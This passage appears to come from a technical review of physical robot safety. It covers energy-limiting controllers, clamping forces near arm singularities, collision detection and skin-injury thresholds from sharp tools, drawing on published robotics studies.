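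A virtual spring with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre pushes with only 100 newtons when it stores 1 joule. One joule from the energy tank goes into compressing the hand, which is fifteen times as stiff as the spring, so the force is almost four times as large. Two designers who both specify a 1-joule budget may therefore be allowing very different forces.

### Lowering the stiffness

The best answer to the wind-up is to make the virtual spring softer as it stretches. Raiola, Cardenas and colleagues, in *Development of a Safety and Energy Aware Impedance Controller for Collaborative Robots*, published such a controller in 2018. They explain it first for a robot that consists of a single mass $m$. Its total energy is the kinetic energy of the mass plus the energy in the spring. While the total stays below the budget $E_{\max}$, the spring keeps its normal stiffness $k_0$. Above it, the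 software calculates a new stiffness:

$$k = \frac{2E_{\max} - m v^2}{(x_d - x)^2}$$

Here $x_d$ is the target, $x$ is the robot's position and $v$ is its velocity. The formula gives the spring whatever part of the budget the motion has not used.

In a clamp the velocity is zero, and multiplying the stiffness by the distance to the target gives a force of

$$F = \frac{2E_{\max}}{x_d - x}$$

This force falls as the target moves away. With a normal stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre and an energy budget of half a joule, the robot reaches its budget when the target is 1.4 centimetres past the hand, where the force is 71 newtons. At 5 centimetres the force is 20 newtons, while an ordinary impedance controller would push with 250. At 10 centimetres it is 10 newtons instead of 500. The highest force the spring can exert on the hand is $\sqrt{2k_0E_{\max}}$, which the engineer can calculate in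 advance because the normal stiffness and the energy budget are both settings.

Lachner and colleagues apply the same idea in a controller that tunes its own parameters to keep the kinetic energy in a collision and the potential energy in a clamp within the budget. They report that experiments validated the controller. The arm is compliant during contact, which they say "eliminates clamping danger", and afterwards it resumes its planned movement without a restart. This answers the objection that an energy budget ignores clamping, because a budget that includes the virtual spring limits the clamping force when the controller softens the spring.

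"Eliminates" is still too strong. The calculation covers force but not pressure, and 71 newtons on the smaller surface would produce 197 newtons per square centimetre, just above the limit. It also assumes that only the spring pushes on the hand. If the robot carries a 3-kilogram workpiece that its gravity compensation does not account for, it presses on the hand with an additional 30 newtons, which the spring's energy does not include. The spring's energy also excludes any fixed pushing force that the program adds, as it might for polishing or screwing.

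Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi object in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) that the method of Lachner and colleagues relies heavily on an exact model of the arm, especially of how its mass is distributed. The objection is fair for collisions, where the controller has to calculate the kinetic energy, but it matters much less for a clamp. A stationary arm has no kinetic energy, and the software can get the stiffness and the distance to the target without a model of the arm's mass.

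### What the softening costs

The controller loses energy when the software softens the spring and gains energy when it stiffens the spring again. If the robot is 5 centimetres from its target when the software raises the stiffness from 400 to 5,000 newtons per metre, the change adds 5.75 joules to the spring, and the controller is no longer passive. Raiola and colleagues therefore add energy tanks, as does *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly*. In the 2018 design, each joint has its own tank. When a tank falls below its minimum, the software reduces the joint's torque rather than cutting it off, because the rest of the arm could drag a joint that has no torque.

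These tanks keep the robot stable when the controller softens its spring, but they do little to protect a trapped hand. The softer spring provides that protection. The tanks also refill when someone pushes the arm. In one test by Raiola and colleagues, a force of 10 newtons acted on the tip of a KUKA arm for one second, and the energy in the tanks rose. A person who struggles against the arm may therefore supply it with energy.

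Their controller also limits power. When the spring would deliver more power than allowed, the software raises the damping, which slows the arm. Raiola and colleagues point out that with a low power limit, the robot is so strongly damped that it falls behind its target and stretches the spring, which then stores more energy. The energy limit in their controller then takes effect, but a controller with only a power limit would lack this protection.

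*Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the 2026 paper, tries to do without tanks. A PD controller is the joint-by-joint version of the spring and damper, with a proportional gain for the stiffness and a derivative gain for the damping. The software multiplies the normal stiffness by a factor

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + (\mathcal{L}/\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

and adds a small term that shares the energy limit out among the joints. $\mathcal{L}$ is the total energy, counting both motion and springs. The factor is close to 1 at low energy, falls to one half when $\mathcal{L}$ equals $\beta$, and falls more sharply the larger $\alpha$ is. The stiffness thus begins to drop before the energy reaches the limit. The team counts this as an advantage over earlier controllers, which respond only once the robot has exceeded its budget.

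To keep the robot stable, the stiffness may rise only as fast as the damping can absorb the added energy. Applied strictly, this condition would prevent any increase while the arm is at rest, so a robot that had gone soft against an obstacle would stay soft permanently. The software therefore lets the stiffness rise in small fixed steps even when the arm is at rest. The team cites another study in which brief violations of a similar condition caused no instability.

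The hardware test used the right arm of TALOS, a humanoid robot, with an energy limit of 0.15 joules, close to the 0.13 joules for a clamped hand. A person pushed against the arm near the shoulder while it was set to hold its position. With ordinary gains, the energy rose to 0.17 joules and the joint turned by 0.185 radians (about 11 degrees). Adaptive gains kept the energy below the limit but made the arm softer, and the joint turned by 0.47 radians (about 27 degrees). The arm also took longer to return to its position, 4.3 seconds instead of 1.5.

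This confirms that the controller limits energy and gives way when pushed, but it is weak evidence about clamping, where the arm pushes a person who cannot move. Here a person was pushing a free arm. The forces were also small. With the normal stiffness of 5 newton metres per radian, the joint's virtual spring produced less than 1 newton metre at 0.185 radians, or about 2 newtons half a metre from the joint. The settings were fairly gentle too, since the factor $r$ was still 0.39 at the 0.15-joule limit.

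The team acknowledges several limitations of the method. Limiting energy does not guarantee safety, because contact area and pressure also matter, and a puncture is still possible with some robot shapes. Limiting energy may also restrict the load the robot can carry. A strong enough push can drive the energy over the limit, and somebody still has to supply the right limit for each situation. The team plans further hardware tests in a wider range of collisions.

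### Limiting the energy the robot is about to gain

*Kinetic Energy constraint*, a summary of part of Joseph's doctoral work, describes another way to obtain a force limit from an energy limit. At every time step, his controller for a KUKA arm chooses the motor torques by solving an optimisation problem that trades off the robot's tasks against each other, subject to fixed constraints. One constraint limits the kinetic energy the robot would have a few steps later. The software estimates the gain in kinetic energy by multiplying the force pushing the robot by the distance it would travel in that time.

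The estimate assumes that nothing is in the way. If a hand blocks the robot, its actual kinetic energy is zero, but the predicted energy isn't, because the motors are pushing and the arm would speed up if the hand were gone. A simplified version shows how this limits the force. An arm of effective mass $m$ that starts from rest under a constant force $F$ gains $F^2T^2/2m$ in the time $T$. Keeping this below a limit $E_{\lim}$ means

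$$F \le \frac{\sqrt{2mE_{\lim}}}{T}$$

The permitted force depends on the look-ahead time $T$, much as it depends on the stiffness for a virtual spring. Doubling $T$ halves the force that the same energy limit permits. The permitted force also depends on the mass, so it changes with the arm's posture.

Joseph tested the constraint on a force sensor fixed to a girder. The arm was to move in a straight line to a goal behind the sensor, so the error kept growing after contact, as it does with a trapped hand. The force levelled off at or just above 72 newtons, slightly over the limit he had set. In another test, a person briefly held the arm back, then let go. The predicted energy had risen to its limit and stayed there after the release, so the arm caught up with its trajectory without a dangerous jump.

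This is good evidence that an energy constraint can stop the wind-up on a real robot, although the robot slightly exceeds the safety limit, so the limit needs a margin. The 72-newton force is also well within the 140-newton limit for a hand. On the 0.36-square-centimetre contact, however, it would produce a pressure of 200 newtons per square centimetre, so whether it hurts still depends on the contact area.

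### A tank that a slow squeeze cannot empty

The 2023 method of Benzi and colleagues is the most directly connected to the industrial rule, and it shows how a proof can be correct and still not cover a clamped hand. They wanted to replace the rule's speed limit, which relies on a rough estimate of the robot's mass and assumes that collisions are fully inelastic. Their energy tank makes available exactly the energy that the rule allows for the nearest part of the body. In free motion, all the arm's kinetic energy must come from the tank, so the arm can never carry more than the permitted amount. The software doesn't need to know the arm's mass to enforce this limit.

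The first version of the proof covers only free motion. During contact, a person who pushes the robot along gives it energy that did not come from the tank, and an obstacle that slows it takes energy away. Benzi and colleagues therefore extended the tank. The software subtracts from the tank's balance the energy that the surroundings put into the robot and adds the energy that they take out. The sum of kinetic energy and tank balance then stays constant, so the limit on kinetic energy also holds during contact.

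During a slow squeeze, the credit cancels the debit. If the arm presses into a hand with 300 newtons at 1 millimetre per second, the motors supply 0.3 watts, which the software debits, and the hand absorbs 0.3 watts, which the software credits. The balance doesn't change and the kinetic energy stays close to zero, so the theorem remains true while the force keeps rising. A plain tank with 1 joule left would at least have run out when the force reached 387 newtons. This tank never runs out, because the software credits it with the energy that contact removes. The same credit lets the robot continue its task after a harmless bump.

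The method's optimiser does not help either. At each step it finds the largest share of the desired force that keeps the tank above its minimum. This condition always multiplies the force by the velocity, so when the arm is at rest, every force satisfies it and the optimiser passes on the full command.

Benzi and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with a KUKA arm moving freely between two positions. They set the energy limit to 1.6 joules when the chest was the nearest part of the body and 2.5 joules when the shoulders were nearest. The arm kept to both limits and often moved faster than the rule's speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 metres per second. At one point it slowed to below the speed limit because other movements of the arm had used up the permitted energy. A speed limit for the robot's hand alone would not have accounted for those movements, so the method has an advantage for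 blows.

Part of the extra speed, though, comes from comparing two different limits. The paper gives the chest a maximum force of 140 newtons and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, which is 0.39 joules by the rule's formula. The speed limit of 0.29 metres per second follows from that 140 newtons, but the energy limit of 1.6 joules corresponds to 280 newtons, which the rule allows only for a blow. For a chest that might get trapped against a wall, the energy limit in the simulation is four times too high, even before the motors start to push.

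### Tanks that also limit power

In the newer designs that Zanella and colleagues survey, the tank has a valve, which is software that limits how quickly energy can leave it. The valve prevents a full tank from releasing its energy violently. It also makes the starting energy less critical, because a large amount does less harm if the robot can draw on it only slowly.

A valve slows down a squeeze as well. If the motors deliver a constant power $P$ into tissue of stiffness $k$, the energy after a time $t$ is $Pt$ and the force is

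$$F = \sqrt{2kPt}$$

With a limit of 1 watt, the force on a hand passes 140 newtons after 0.13 seconds and reaches 387 newtons after one second. With a limit of a tenth of a watt, it takes 1.3 seconds to reach 140 newtons and ten seconds to reach 387. That may be long enough for a person to pull the hand away or for a force sensor to stop the robot. But at that limit the robot can lift a one-kilogram part at only 1 centimetre per second, which makes it nearly useless. If nobody intervenes, the force still ends up just as high, because the valve limits power and the arm delivers none once it has stopped moving.

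Limiting both energy and power is also difficult. Zanella and colleagues describe a recent tank that guarantees an upper limit on power and a lower limit on energy, so that the robot can finish its task. It cannot strictly enforce chosen upper limits on both energy and power at the same time. The energy stays bounded because the system is passive, but the engineer cannot set the bound, which makes it difficult to check the robot against the industrial rule.

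### Is a passive robot a safe robot?

Zanella and colleagues call equating passivity with safety a "frequently encountered misconception" and cite three works in connection with it. The criticism comes from inside the field, since Stramigioli, a co-author of the review, also co-authored the controllers by Raiola and by Lachner. Zanella and colleagues object to the sudden release of stored energy but don't ask engineers to give up passivity. Califano and colleagues had already warned of such releases in 2022.

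This argument is correct, but the remedy for a sudden release, which is to store less energy and limit power, does not help a trapped hand. A robot pressing on a hand with 387 newtons may have a nearly empty energy tank and deliver no power at all. Clamping is therefore a separate and in some ways stronger reason not to equate passivity with safety, since the danger remains after the engineer has dealt with sudden release.

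Lachner and colleagues avoid the mistake that the review describes, because they limit the energy in the virtual spring, which is a much stronger requirement than passivity. A sceptic could still dispute whether one energy value is enough. If the engineer has set a maximum stiffness, compensated accurately for gravity and made the surfaces blunt, one value can keep the force on a hand within the limit. Otherwise the same value permits anything from a light touch to a painful squeeze, and the engineer has to measure the force.

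Another gap listed in the review is that nobody has yet explored how to combine controllers that limit energy and power with a policy for what the robot does after an impact, such as backing away. SARA shield comes close, as it checks energy before contact and uses a force sensor afterward.

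## A nearly straight arm pressing on a trapped head

How hard a robot arm can press on a trapped person depends on its posture as well as its controller. The same motor torque produces a moderate force when the elbow is bent and a very large one when the arm is almost straight. In a 2007 paper, Haddadin and colleagues analyzed this effect for a person whose head is caught between a robot and a wall. They found that even DLR's lightweight arm, which was designed for contact with people, could in theory break a bone in the face while hardly moving.

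### How straightening multiplies the force

Take an arm with two links of length $L = 0.4$ metres and a motor in the elbow that produces a torque $\tau$ of 40 newton metres. The tip pushes directly away from the shoulder. If the elbow is bent by an angle $\theta$ from straight and opens at $\omega$ radians per second, the tip moves outwards at

$$v = L\,\omega\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

Without friction, the power that the motor supplies, $\tau\omega$, equals the power at the tip, $Fv$. The force is therefore

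$$F = \frac{\tau}{L\,\sin(\theta/2)}$$

The table shows the result for an elbow that opens at half a radian (about 29 degrees) per second.

| Elbow bend from straight | Distance left to full stretch (mm) | Force at the tip (N) | Speed of the tip (cm/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 107 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 30° | 27 | 386 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 10° | 3 | 1,147 | 1.7 | 20 |
| 2° | 0.1 | 5,730 | 0.35 | 20 |

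The same effect lets people carry loads on nearly straight legs that would be too heavy for them to carry in a deep squat. At full stretch, the formula divides by zero and the force has no upper limit. Roboticists call this posture a singularity.

The power stays at 20 watts throughout and the tip slows as the force rises, so a limit on power or tip speed that allows the first row also allows the last.

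An energy budget has the same gap if the virtual spring sits in the joints, as it does in a PD controller. A joint spring with a stiffness of 50 newton metres per radian that stores 1 joule produces a torque of 10 newton metres. This torque produces a force at the tip of 50 newtons with the elbow bent by 60 degrees and 287 newtons at 10 degrees. A virtual spring attached to the robot's hand avoids most of the problem, because the software calculates the torques from the force set at the hand. A push of 100 newtons at 10 degrees requires only 3.5 newton metres at the elbow.

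### Breaking an upper jaw slowly

DLR's Lightweight Robot III weighs 14 kilograms, can lift about its own weight and reaches 1.1 metres. The most dangerous movement in the analysis is the switch from elbow up to elbow down, during which the arm passes through full stretch. From the maximum torque of each joint, the analysis calculates the greatest force the arm could push with at each position of its tip. It treats the arm as rigid and assumes that it moves too slowly for inertia to matter.

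They then compared this push with the resistance of the upper jaw, which has a stiffness of about 100,000 newtons per metre and breaks at 660 newtons. The arm therefore has to press the bone in by 6.6 millimetres, which takes

$$\frac{660^2}{2 \times 100{,}000} \approx 2.2 \text{ joules}$$

This is the work needed to lift a one-kilogram part 22 centimetres. The elbow motor in the example does this much work by turning about three degrees at full torque.

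According to the analysis, the danger begins more than 27 centimetres before full stretch. If the arm meets the clamped head between there and the last 6.6 millimetres, it can reach 660 newtons. Later contact is less dangerous, because the arm passes through full stretch before it has pressed the bone in far enough to break it. Besides the fracture, Haddadin and colleagues mention possible neck injuries if the trunk is trapped while the robot keeps pushing the head, and injuries from bone fragments.

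An energy limit has one advantage over a torque limit here, because the 2.2 joules needed to break the jaw in this model are the same in every posture. This supports Lachner and colleagues' case for a limit that does not depend on coordinates. If the robot's motion and motors together could put less than 2.2 joules into the jaw, it would not break in this model, however straight the arm was. But as with a clamped hand, such a low limit leaves little energy for ordinary work, and it would not prevent pain.

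The team's remedy was collision detection. The robot compares the torques in its joints with those its movement should produce and treats a large enough difference as a collision. With a threshold of 5 per cent of the maximum torque, the dangerous region shrank from 27 centimetres to about 2. This result assumes ideal detection and a robot that stops instantly.

The detector is also less sensitive when the arm is nearly straight. In the two-link arm, 5 per cent of the maximum torque is 2 newton metres. Producing that torque takes a force at the tip of 10 newtons with the elbow bent 60 degrees, 57 newtons at 10 degrees and 287 newtons at 2 degrees. A push along a nearly straight arm goes mostly into the links and bearings and hardly turns the elbow, which is why some dangerous region remains even with ideal detection.

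### Corrections and tests on a dummy

*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009), the journal version, gives the same 2 centimetres for a threshold of 10 per cent. A lower threshold should leave a smaller region, so the two papers are inconsistent unless "about 2 centimetres" is loosely rounded. If the later paper is right, a 5 per cent threshold protects slightly better than the team first reported.

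The journal version also simulates the whole arm, including its flexible joints, instead of assuming that it stops instantly. The joints turned at their maximum speed of 120 degrees per second, and the threshold was 2 per cent, the lowest the team could achieve. The simulated head was 16 millimetres short of the arm's full stretch, which left the arm enough room to break the jaw. After detecting the contact, the arm reversed and came to rest 50 millimetres short of full stretch, and the force stayed below 660 newtons. This supports collision detection more strongly than the 2007 calculation did, but it is still a simulation, and the team warns that bone data from cadavers vary widely and do not apply to children or elderly people.

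In *The “DLR Crash Report”* (2009), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues then drove the real arm through full stretch against a clamped crash-test dummy. Neither the head nor the chest exceeded its tolerance values. When the arm met the chest close to full stretch, the chest gave way enough for the arm to straighten completely and continue moving. When it met the chest more than 80 millimetres before full stretch, the joints reached their maximum torque and a built-in safety stop ended the push. The chest compressed most, by 12 millimetres, when contact came 75 millimetres before full stretch. This was more than twice the compression in the light arm's free collisions with the chest.

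The real arm did not produce the unlimited force that the formula predicts, because real arms bend and this one stops when its joints are overloaded. The test is weaker evidence about the jaw, because a chest is much softer than a facial bone. The team left jaw tests, which need special face dummies, for later. A stiffer arm without torque sensors in its joints might also be more dangerous.

### Why low weight protects against a blow

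In DLR's free collisions, extra robot mass hardly raised the head-injury score, and at up to 2 metres per second the chance of a serious injury was at most about 0.15 per cent. The journal version explains this with two masses and a spring between them. The peak force in a free collision is

$$F_{\max} = v\,\sqrt{K\,\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}}$$

where $K$ is the contact stiffness and $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the effective masses of robot and head. For a very heavy robot, the fraction approaches $m_H$ and the robot's mass no longer matters. An effective mass of 17 kilograms already produces 90 per cent of the highest possible force, which implies a head of about 4 kilograms. DLR's light arm, also with about 4 kilograms, produces 71 per cent. The KR500 has an effective mass of 1,870 kilograms and hits only about 40 per cent harder than the light arm. Being hit by it at 2 metres per second is much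 like walking into a wall at that speed.

In simulations with cautious assumptions, a heavy robot could break most bones of the face at 0.5 to 1 metre per second, even if the head was free to move. The 2007 paper's claim that blows to an unclamped head or chest are never life-threatening at typical robot speeds also holds only up to a certain speed. In the Crash Report, the KR500 hit a dummy's unclamped chest at 4.1 metres per second and compressed it to a potentially lethal depth. At 2 metres per second, the chest injury was just above the lowest grade.

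When the head is against a wall, the peak force is $v\sqrt{K m_R}$, as for a trapped hand, and keeps growing with the robot's mass. For the light arm and the upper jaw, this formula gives about 630 newtons at 1 metre per second and 1,260 at 2, close to the results of DLR's more detailed simulations. DLR also simulated robots hitting a clamped chest at 2 metres per second. The light arm compressed the chest by 14 millimetres without injury, while the KR500 compressed it by at least 228 millimetres, which counts as fatal.

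Later measurements on a real industrial robot show the same contrast. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a heavy KUKA Cybertech stayed within the 280-newton limit in free collisions even without padding, but the force exceeded 500 newtons in clamping tests above 0.3 metres per second. The study concludes that this robot needs a protective skin wherever there is any risk of clamping, even at low speed.

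When a robot strikes a trapped head, low mass helps a great deal, and energy is a good guide to the danger. An effective mass of 4 kilograms carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second, just under the 2.2 needed to break the jaw, and 8 joules at 2 metres per second. In the slow squeeze, the motors supply the energy after contact begins. If each link of the two-link arm weighs 5 kilograms, the nearly straight arm in the table has less than 0.02 joules of kinetic energy. Lighter links would reduce that further without changing the push. Zanella and colleagues recommend reducing a robot's inertia along likely directions of contact. This is sound advice against blows, but lower inertia does not limit the force a strong motor can exert through a nearly straight elbow.

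### Keeping the elbow bent

The simplest remedy is to keep the arm from straightening. If the elbow of the two-link arm must stay bent by at least 30 degrees, the arm loses 27 millimetres of its 80-centimetre reach, and its force cannot exceed 386 newtons. That is still well above the 140 newtons allowed on a clamped hand. Meeting that limit would require a bend of at least 91 degrees, which would shorten the arm's reach by 24 centimetres.

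How much reach DLR's arm must give up depends on how well its collision detection works. If the space the arm can reach is roughly a ball, giving up the last 2 centimetres of its 1.1-metre reach removes about 5 per cent of that space, and giving up 27 centimetres removes more than half.

Manufacturers already offer the necessary software. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* lists upper and lower limits for each joint's position among the safety functions users can set. DGUV recommends using safe position monitoring to keep the robot away from the neck and head, and monitoring individual joints where the hazard requires it. This may be enough in a fixed workcell, but the journal version cautions that robots like DLR's are meant to share a changing workspace with people, where human error can still lead to clamping with the arm nearly straight.

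### Detecting the contact

Collision detection cannot soften a hard blow to the head. In the dummy tests, the force peak lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds and was almost over before the torque in the joints began to rise. Even when an acceleration sensor at the point of impact triggered the reaction, the injury scores did not change. The same detector works against a slow squeeze, which leaves more time to react.

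Later studies measured clamping forces on other machines. *SafePR* (2025) tested contact detection on a parallel robot, in which several legs move one platform. All clamping forces stayed within the ISO/TS 15066 limits, and in one trial the force had dropped to nearly zero after about 100 milliseconds. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports an average force of 98 newtons in clamping tests, with a spread of 44, against a limit of 140. If the spread is a standard deviation, some presses probably came close to the limit or exceeded it. The study recommends measuring the force at every point of a task where clamping might occur, which is sensible because the force depends so strongly on posture.

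A force sensor at the robot's hand measures the push directly, so it does not lose sensitivity when the arm is nearly straight, but it misses contact further up the arm.

### Limiting the torque

Halving the torque halves the arm's force in every posture and shrinks the dangerous region. With 40 newton metres at the elbow, the two-link arm can break the jaw if contact begins less than about 16 millimetres before full stretch; with 20, the distance is about 9 millimetres. But a fixed torque limit low enough to be safe near full stretch would make the arm too weak in every other posture.

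The software can lower the torque limit as the arm straightens, because the elbow angle is known. To keep the force within 140 newtons, it may allow 28 newton metres at 60 degrees but only 4.9 at 10 degrees, on top of the torque that holds up the arm's own weight. *Safe robot compliance strategies in potential human clamping situations* (Hirt, 2018) limits the contact force only where a person could get trapped. The software uses a model of the surroundings and typical sizes of body parts to look for gaps in which someone could be clamped. Hirt tested the controller on a seven-joint arm with human participants. The robot keeps its strength elsewhere, as long as the model of the surroundings is correct.

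A torque limit also controls the force less accurately as the arm straightens. When the elbow is bent by 10 degrees, an error of 1 newton metre in its torque changes the force by 29 newtons. Adding a position limit solves much of this problem. If the elbow always stays bent by at least 30 degrees, the permitted torque never has to fall below 14.5 newton metres, and the same error changes the force by no more than 10 newtons.

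## A knife or needle held by a slow robot

A robot holding a sharp tool can injure someone with far less force than the hundreds or thousands of newtons a nearly straight arm can exert. Skin tears where the local stress exceeds its strength, and a point or edge concentrates the force on a tiny area. The skin also moves only a short distance before it tears, so the injury takes little energy.

### How sharpness concentrates the load

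Park, Haddadin and colleagues, in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, calculated the stress on a person's head when a rounded part of a robot hits it. In their model the greatest stress is

$$\sigma = \frac{3F}{2\pi\delta}\left(\frac{1}{R_r}+\frac{1}{R_h}\right)$$

where $F$ is the force, $\delta$ is how far robot and head have pressed into each other, and $R_r$ and $R_h$ are their radii of curvature. A smaller robot radius means that a smaller patch of skin carries the load. The team simulated a 4.5-kilogram impactor hitting a free head at 3.5 metres per second. When the radius shrank from 30 millimetres to 8, the force stayed a little above 4,000 newtons, but the stress doubled from 13.6 to 27 megapascals (1,360 to 2,700 newtons per square centimetre).

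Both impactors were still blunt. The formula holds only if the impactor's radius is larger than the contact patch, so it doesn't apply to a knife, whose edge may have a radius of a few thousandths of a millimetre. The point at which a blade cuts skin has to be measured instead.

A needle hurts more than a foam ball that delivers the same energy because nerve endings respond to how quickly and unevenly the tissue deforms, as Zanella and colleagues explain. Only the needle sets off the fast fibres that carry sharp pain.

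The industrial rule's pressure limits for blunt contact could in principle cover a needle too. A limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre would allow a tip with an area of 0.1 square millimetres to press with at most 0.19 newtons, about the weight of 20 grams. A robot arm that detects contact only at 10 newtons cannot stay within that limit.

### Stabs, cuts, abrasions and bruises

In 2007, Haddadin and colleagues collected injury figures from forensic medicine and biomechanics. Each kind of wound has its own predictor.

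| Injury | What happens | Predictor | Figure quoted in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stab | A point goes through the skin into the tissue below | Penetration force | 76.5 N on bare skin, 173.2 N through three layers of clothing (means) |
| Cut | An edge parts the skin | Sharpness of the edge, with force or energy | None |
| Abrasion | A corner or edge scrapes sideways over the skin | Energy | About 100 J |
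| Bruise | A blow or squeeze damages tissue under the skin | Energy per area | 2.52 J/cm² |

The mean force needed to stab bare skin is 76.5 newtons, little more than half the 140 newtons that the industrial rule allows when a blunt surface clamps a hand. A robot that respects the 140-newton limit can therefore still stab a bare hand. The controller from the clamped-hand example, with its half joule and its stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, can push with up to 71 newtons, which may still be enough because some stabs need less than the mean. Three layers of clothing raise the mean above the clamping limit, but few people cover their hands with three layers.

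A hundred joules may be enough to scrape the skin, but the figure is much too high to serve as a safety limit for abrasions, because far less energy also causes them. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, counted 50 abrasions on pig paws, although their pendulum never carried more than about 19 joules. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms would have to move at 7 metres per second to carry 100 joules.

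Whether a given energy causes a bruise depends on the contact area. The 0.13 joules that the rule implies for a clamped hand amount to 2.52 joules per square centimetre if they all go into about 5 square millimetres of skin. According to the 2007 paper, bleeding under the skin begins at even lower energy densities.

### The energy of a stab

Suppose the skin sinks in by 10 millimetres before it tears, and the force rises steadily to 76.5 newtons. The work is then

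$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 76.5 \times 0.010 \approx 0.4 \text{ joules}$$

This is an estimate that assumes 10 millimetres. The result would be 0.2 joules with 5 millimetres and 0.6 joules with 15. Skin also stiffens as it stretches, so the force rises slowly at first and the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

Even so, the estimate is good enough to compare with energy budgets. A tank with 1 joule left could hold enough energy for two such stabs. A limit on power would not prevent them either, because at 1 centimetre per second the push takes less than 0.8 watts.

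A 4-kilogram arm coasting with its motors off carries 0.4 joules at about 0.44 metres per second. At 0.25 metres per second it carries only about a third of that energy, so a slow arm stabs someone only if its motors keep pushing. A position controller keeps them pushing when its target position is beneath the skin.

### DLR's tests with household tools

In *Soft-tissue injury in robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2010) reported experiments on biological tissue with sharp tools held by a robot. As far as they knew, these were the first such experiments in robotics. A longer article, *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011), judged countermeasures by how much they reduced the measured injury. The tools were a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver, all as sharp as when bought. The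 team glued them into rigid mountings so that a loose handle would not soften the contact.

In a test on a block of silicone, DLR's lightweight arm drove a kitchen knife towards a target 80 millimetres inside the block at 0.25 metres per second. An early ISO rule accepted that speed as sufficient protection by itself. When the robot did not react to the contact, the blade went in 35 millimetres and the force reached 220 newtons. If the force rose steadily, the knife did almost 4 joules of work. The arm's motion can have supplied hardly any of that energy, so nearly all of it must have come from the motors. The low speed evidently did little to limit the force. Silicone is a poor substitute for flesh, and the depth in a person would differ.

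The team then tested the tools on a pig's leg. Robotiq's *Are you still doubting collaborative robots safety*, a blog post about DLR's video, lists a butter knife, scissors, a steak knife and screwdrivers, and gives a speed of 0.64 metres per second for the stabs without collision detection. The tools visibly went into the meat. With detection on, the penetration was 0 millimetres, according to *Anti collision safety on an industrial robot*, another description of the video. The last test was on Haddadin's own arm, according to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*.

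A stab takes longer than a blow to the head, so detection can prevent a stab even though it cannot soften the blow. A knife moving at 0.64 metres per second takes about 16 milliseconds to push the skin in by 10 millimetres, and one moving at 0.25 metres per second takes 40 milliseconds.

How much of this time the robot can use depends on its detection threshold. The skin in the estimate resists with 7.65 newtons per millimetre. With its elbow bent by 60 degrees, the two-link arm detects a push at 10 newtons, when it has pressed the skin in by 1.3 millimetres and has 8.7 millimetres left to stop. With the elbow bent by 10 degrees, it detects the push only at 57 newtons and has 2.5 millimetres left. To stop from 0.64 metres per second in that distance, the arm would have to brake at more than eight times the acceleration of gravity, even if the software reacted instantly.

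A sharper tool cuts skin at a lower force, so the detector is less likely to react in time. If a blade opens the skin at 5 newtons, a detector with a threshold of 10 newtons reacts only after the person is bleeding. Of DLR's five tools, the scalpel is the most likely to injure someone before the detector reacts, and a blunt screwdriver is the least likely. The detector is therefore least effective against shallow cuts where protection is most needed, though it can still keep a shallow cut from becoming deep.

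The trial also involved a single volunteer who knew what was coming, so it was more a demonstration than a safety test. Someone in a kitchen may turn round and walk into the knife. SARA shield, the safety system described earlier, assumes that a hand can move at up to 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person can injure their hand on a knife that the robot is holding still.

### Newer measurements on pig paws

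DLR tested real tools, but too few to derive a general limit. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), Kirschner, Yang and colleagues used simple shapes and many more impacts. They mounted part of a pig's foot on one pendulum and hit it with another, which represented the robot. The robot pendulum had an effective mass of 3 to 9 kilograms and struck at 0.25 to 2 metres per second. The foot's small rear claws represented fingers. The robot pendulum carried one of three aluminium shapes: the ridge of a right-angled wedge, the corner of a tetrahedron (which the team calls an edge) or a sheet 1.5 millimetres thick.

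They carried out 720 impacts. The table gives the share that cut the skin when the pendulum with the paw had an effective mass of 6.4 kilograms, roughly that of a whole arm.

| Shape | Up to 2 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 31.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Corner | 62.7% | 31.7% | 16.7% |
| Sheet | 39.6% | 6.3% | 0% |

With a lighter arm of 2.6 kilograms, no shape cut the skin at speeds up to half a metre per second. The team concludes that cuts are unlikely below this speed. The results for the wedge and the sheet fit that conclusion, but with the heavier arm, the corner still cut the skin in one impact out of six.

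Their force readings were less useful. With the corner, impacts that left no mark averaged 57 newtons and those that cut averaged 448, but the second figure varied by 246 newtons either way and the sensor was only rated up to 500. In the 2026 study, Kirschner and colleagues found no pattern in the forces, possibly because the contacts were so short, and left them out. Energy did rise with the severity of the injury. For blows, this supports using controllers that limit energy, as long as they have a separate limit for each shape.

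The 2026 study provides such limits. It combines the earlier impacts with drop tests on paws that could not recoil and with 1,080 new impacts at an angle. For each shape and type of contact, the threshold is the energy below which only 5 per cent of the injuries occurred. For a head-on impact on a free paw, the threshold is between 0.15 and 0.91 joules, depending on the shape. For a trapped paw, it is only 0.05 to 0.09 joules.

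These values are below even the 0.13 joules for a blunt clamp of the hand, and far below the estimate of 0.4 joules for a stab. The large difference from the stab estimate is plausible because the thin skin over a finger bone cannot sink in by 10 millimetres. To stay under these values, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms may move at no more than 0.16 to 0.21 metres per second near a hand that could get trapped.

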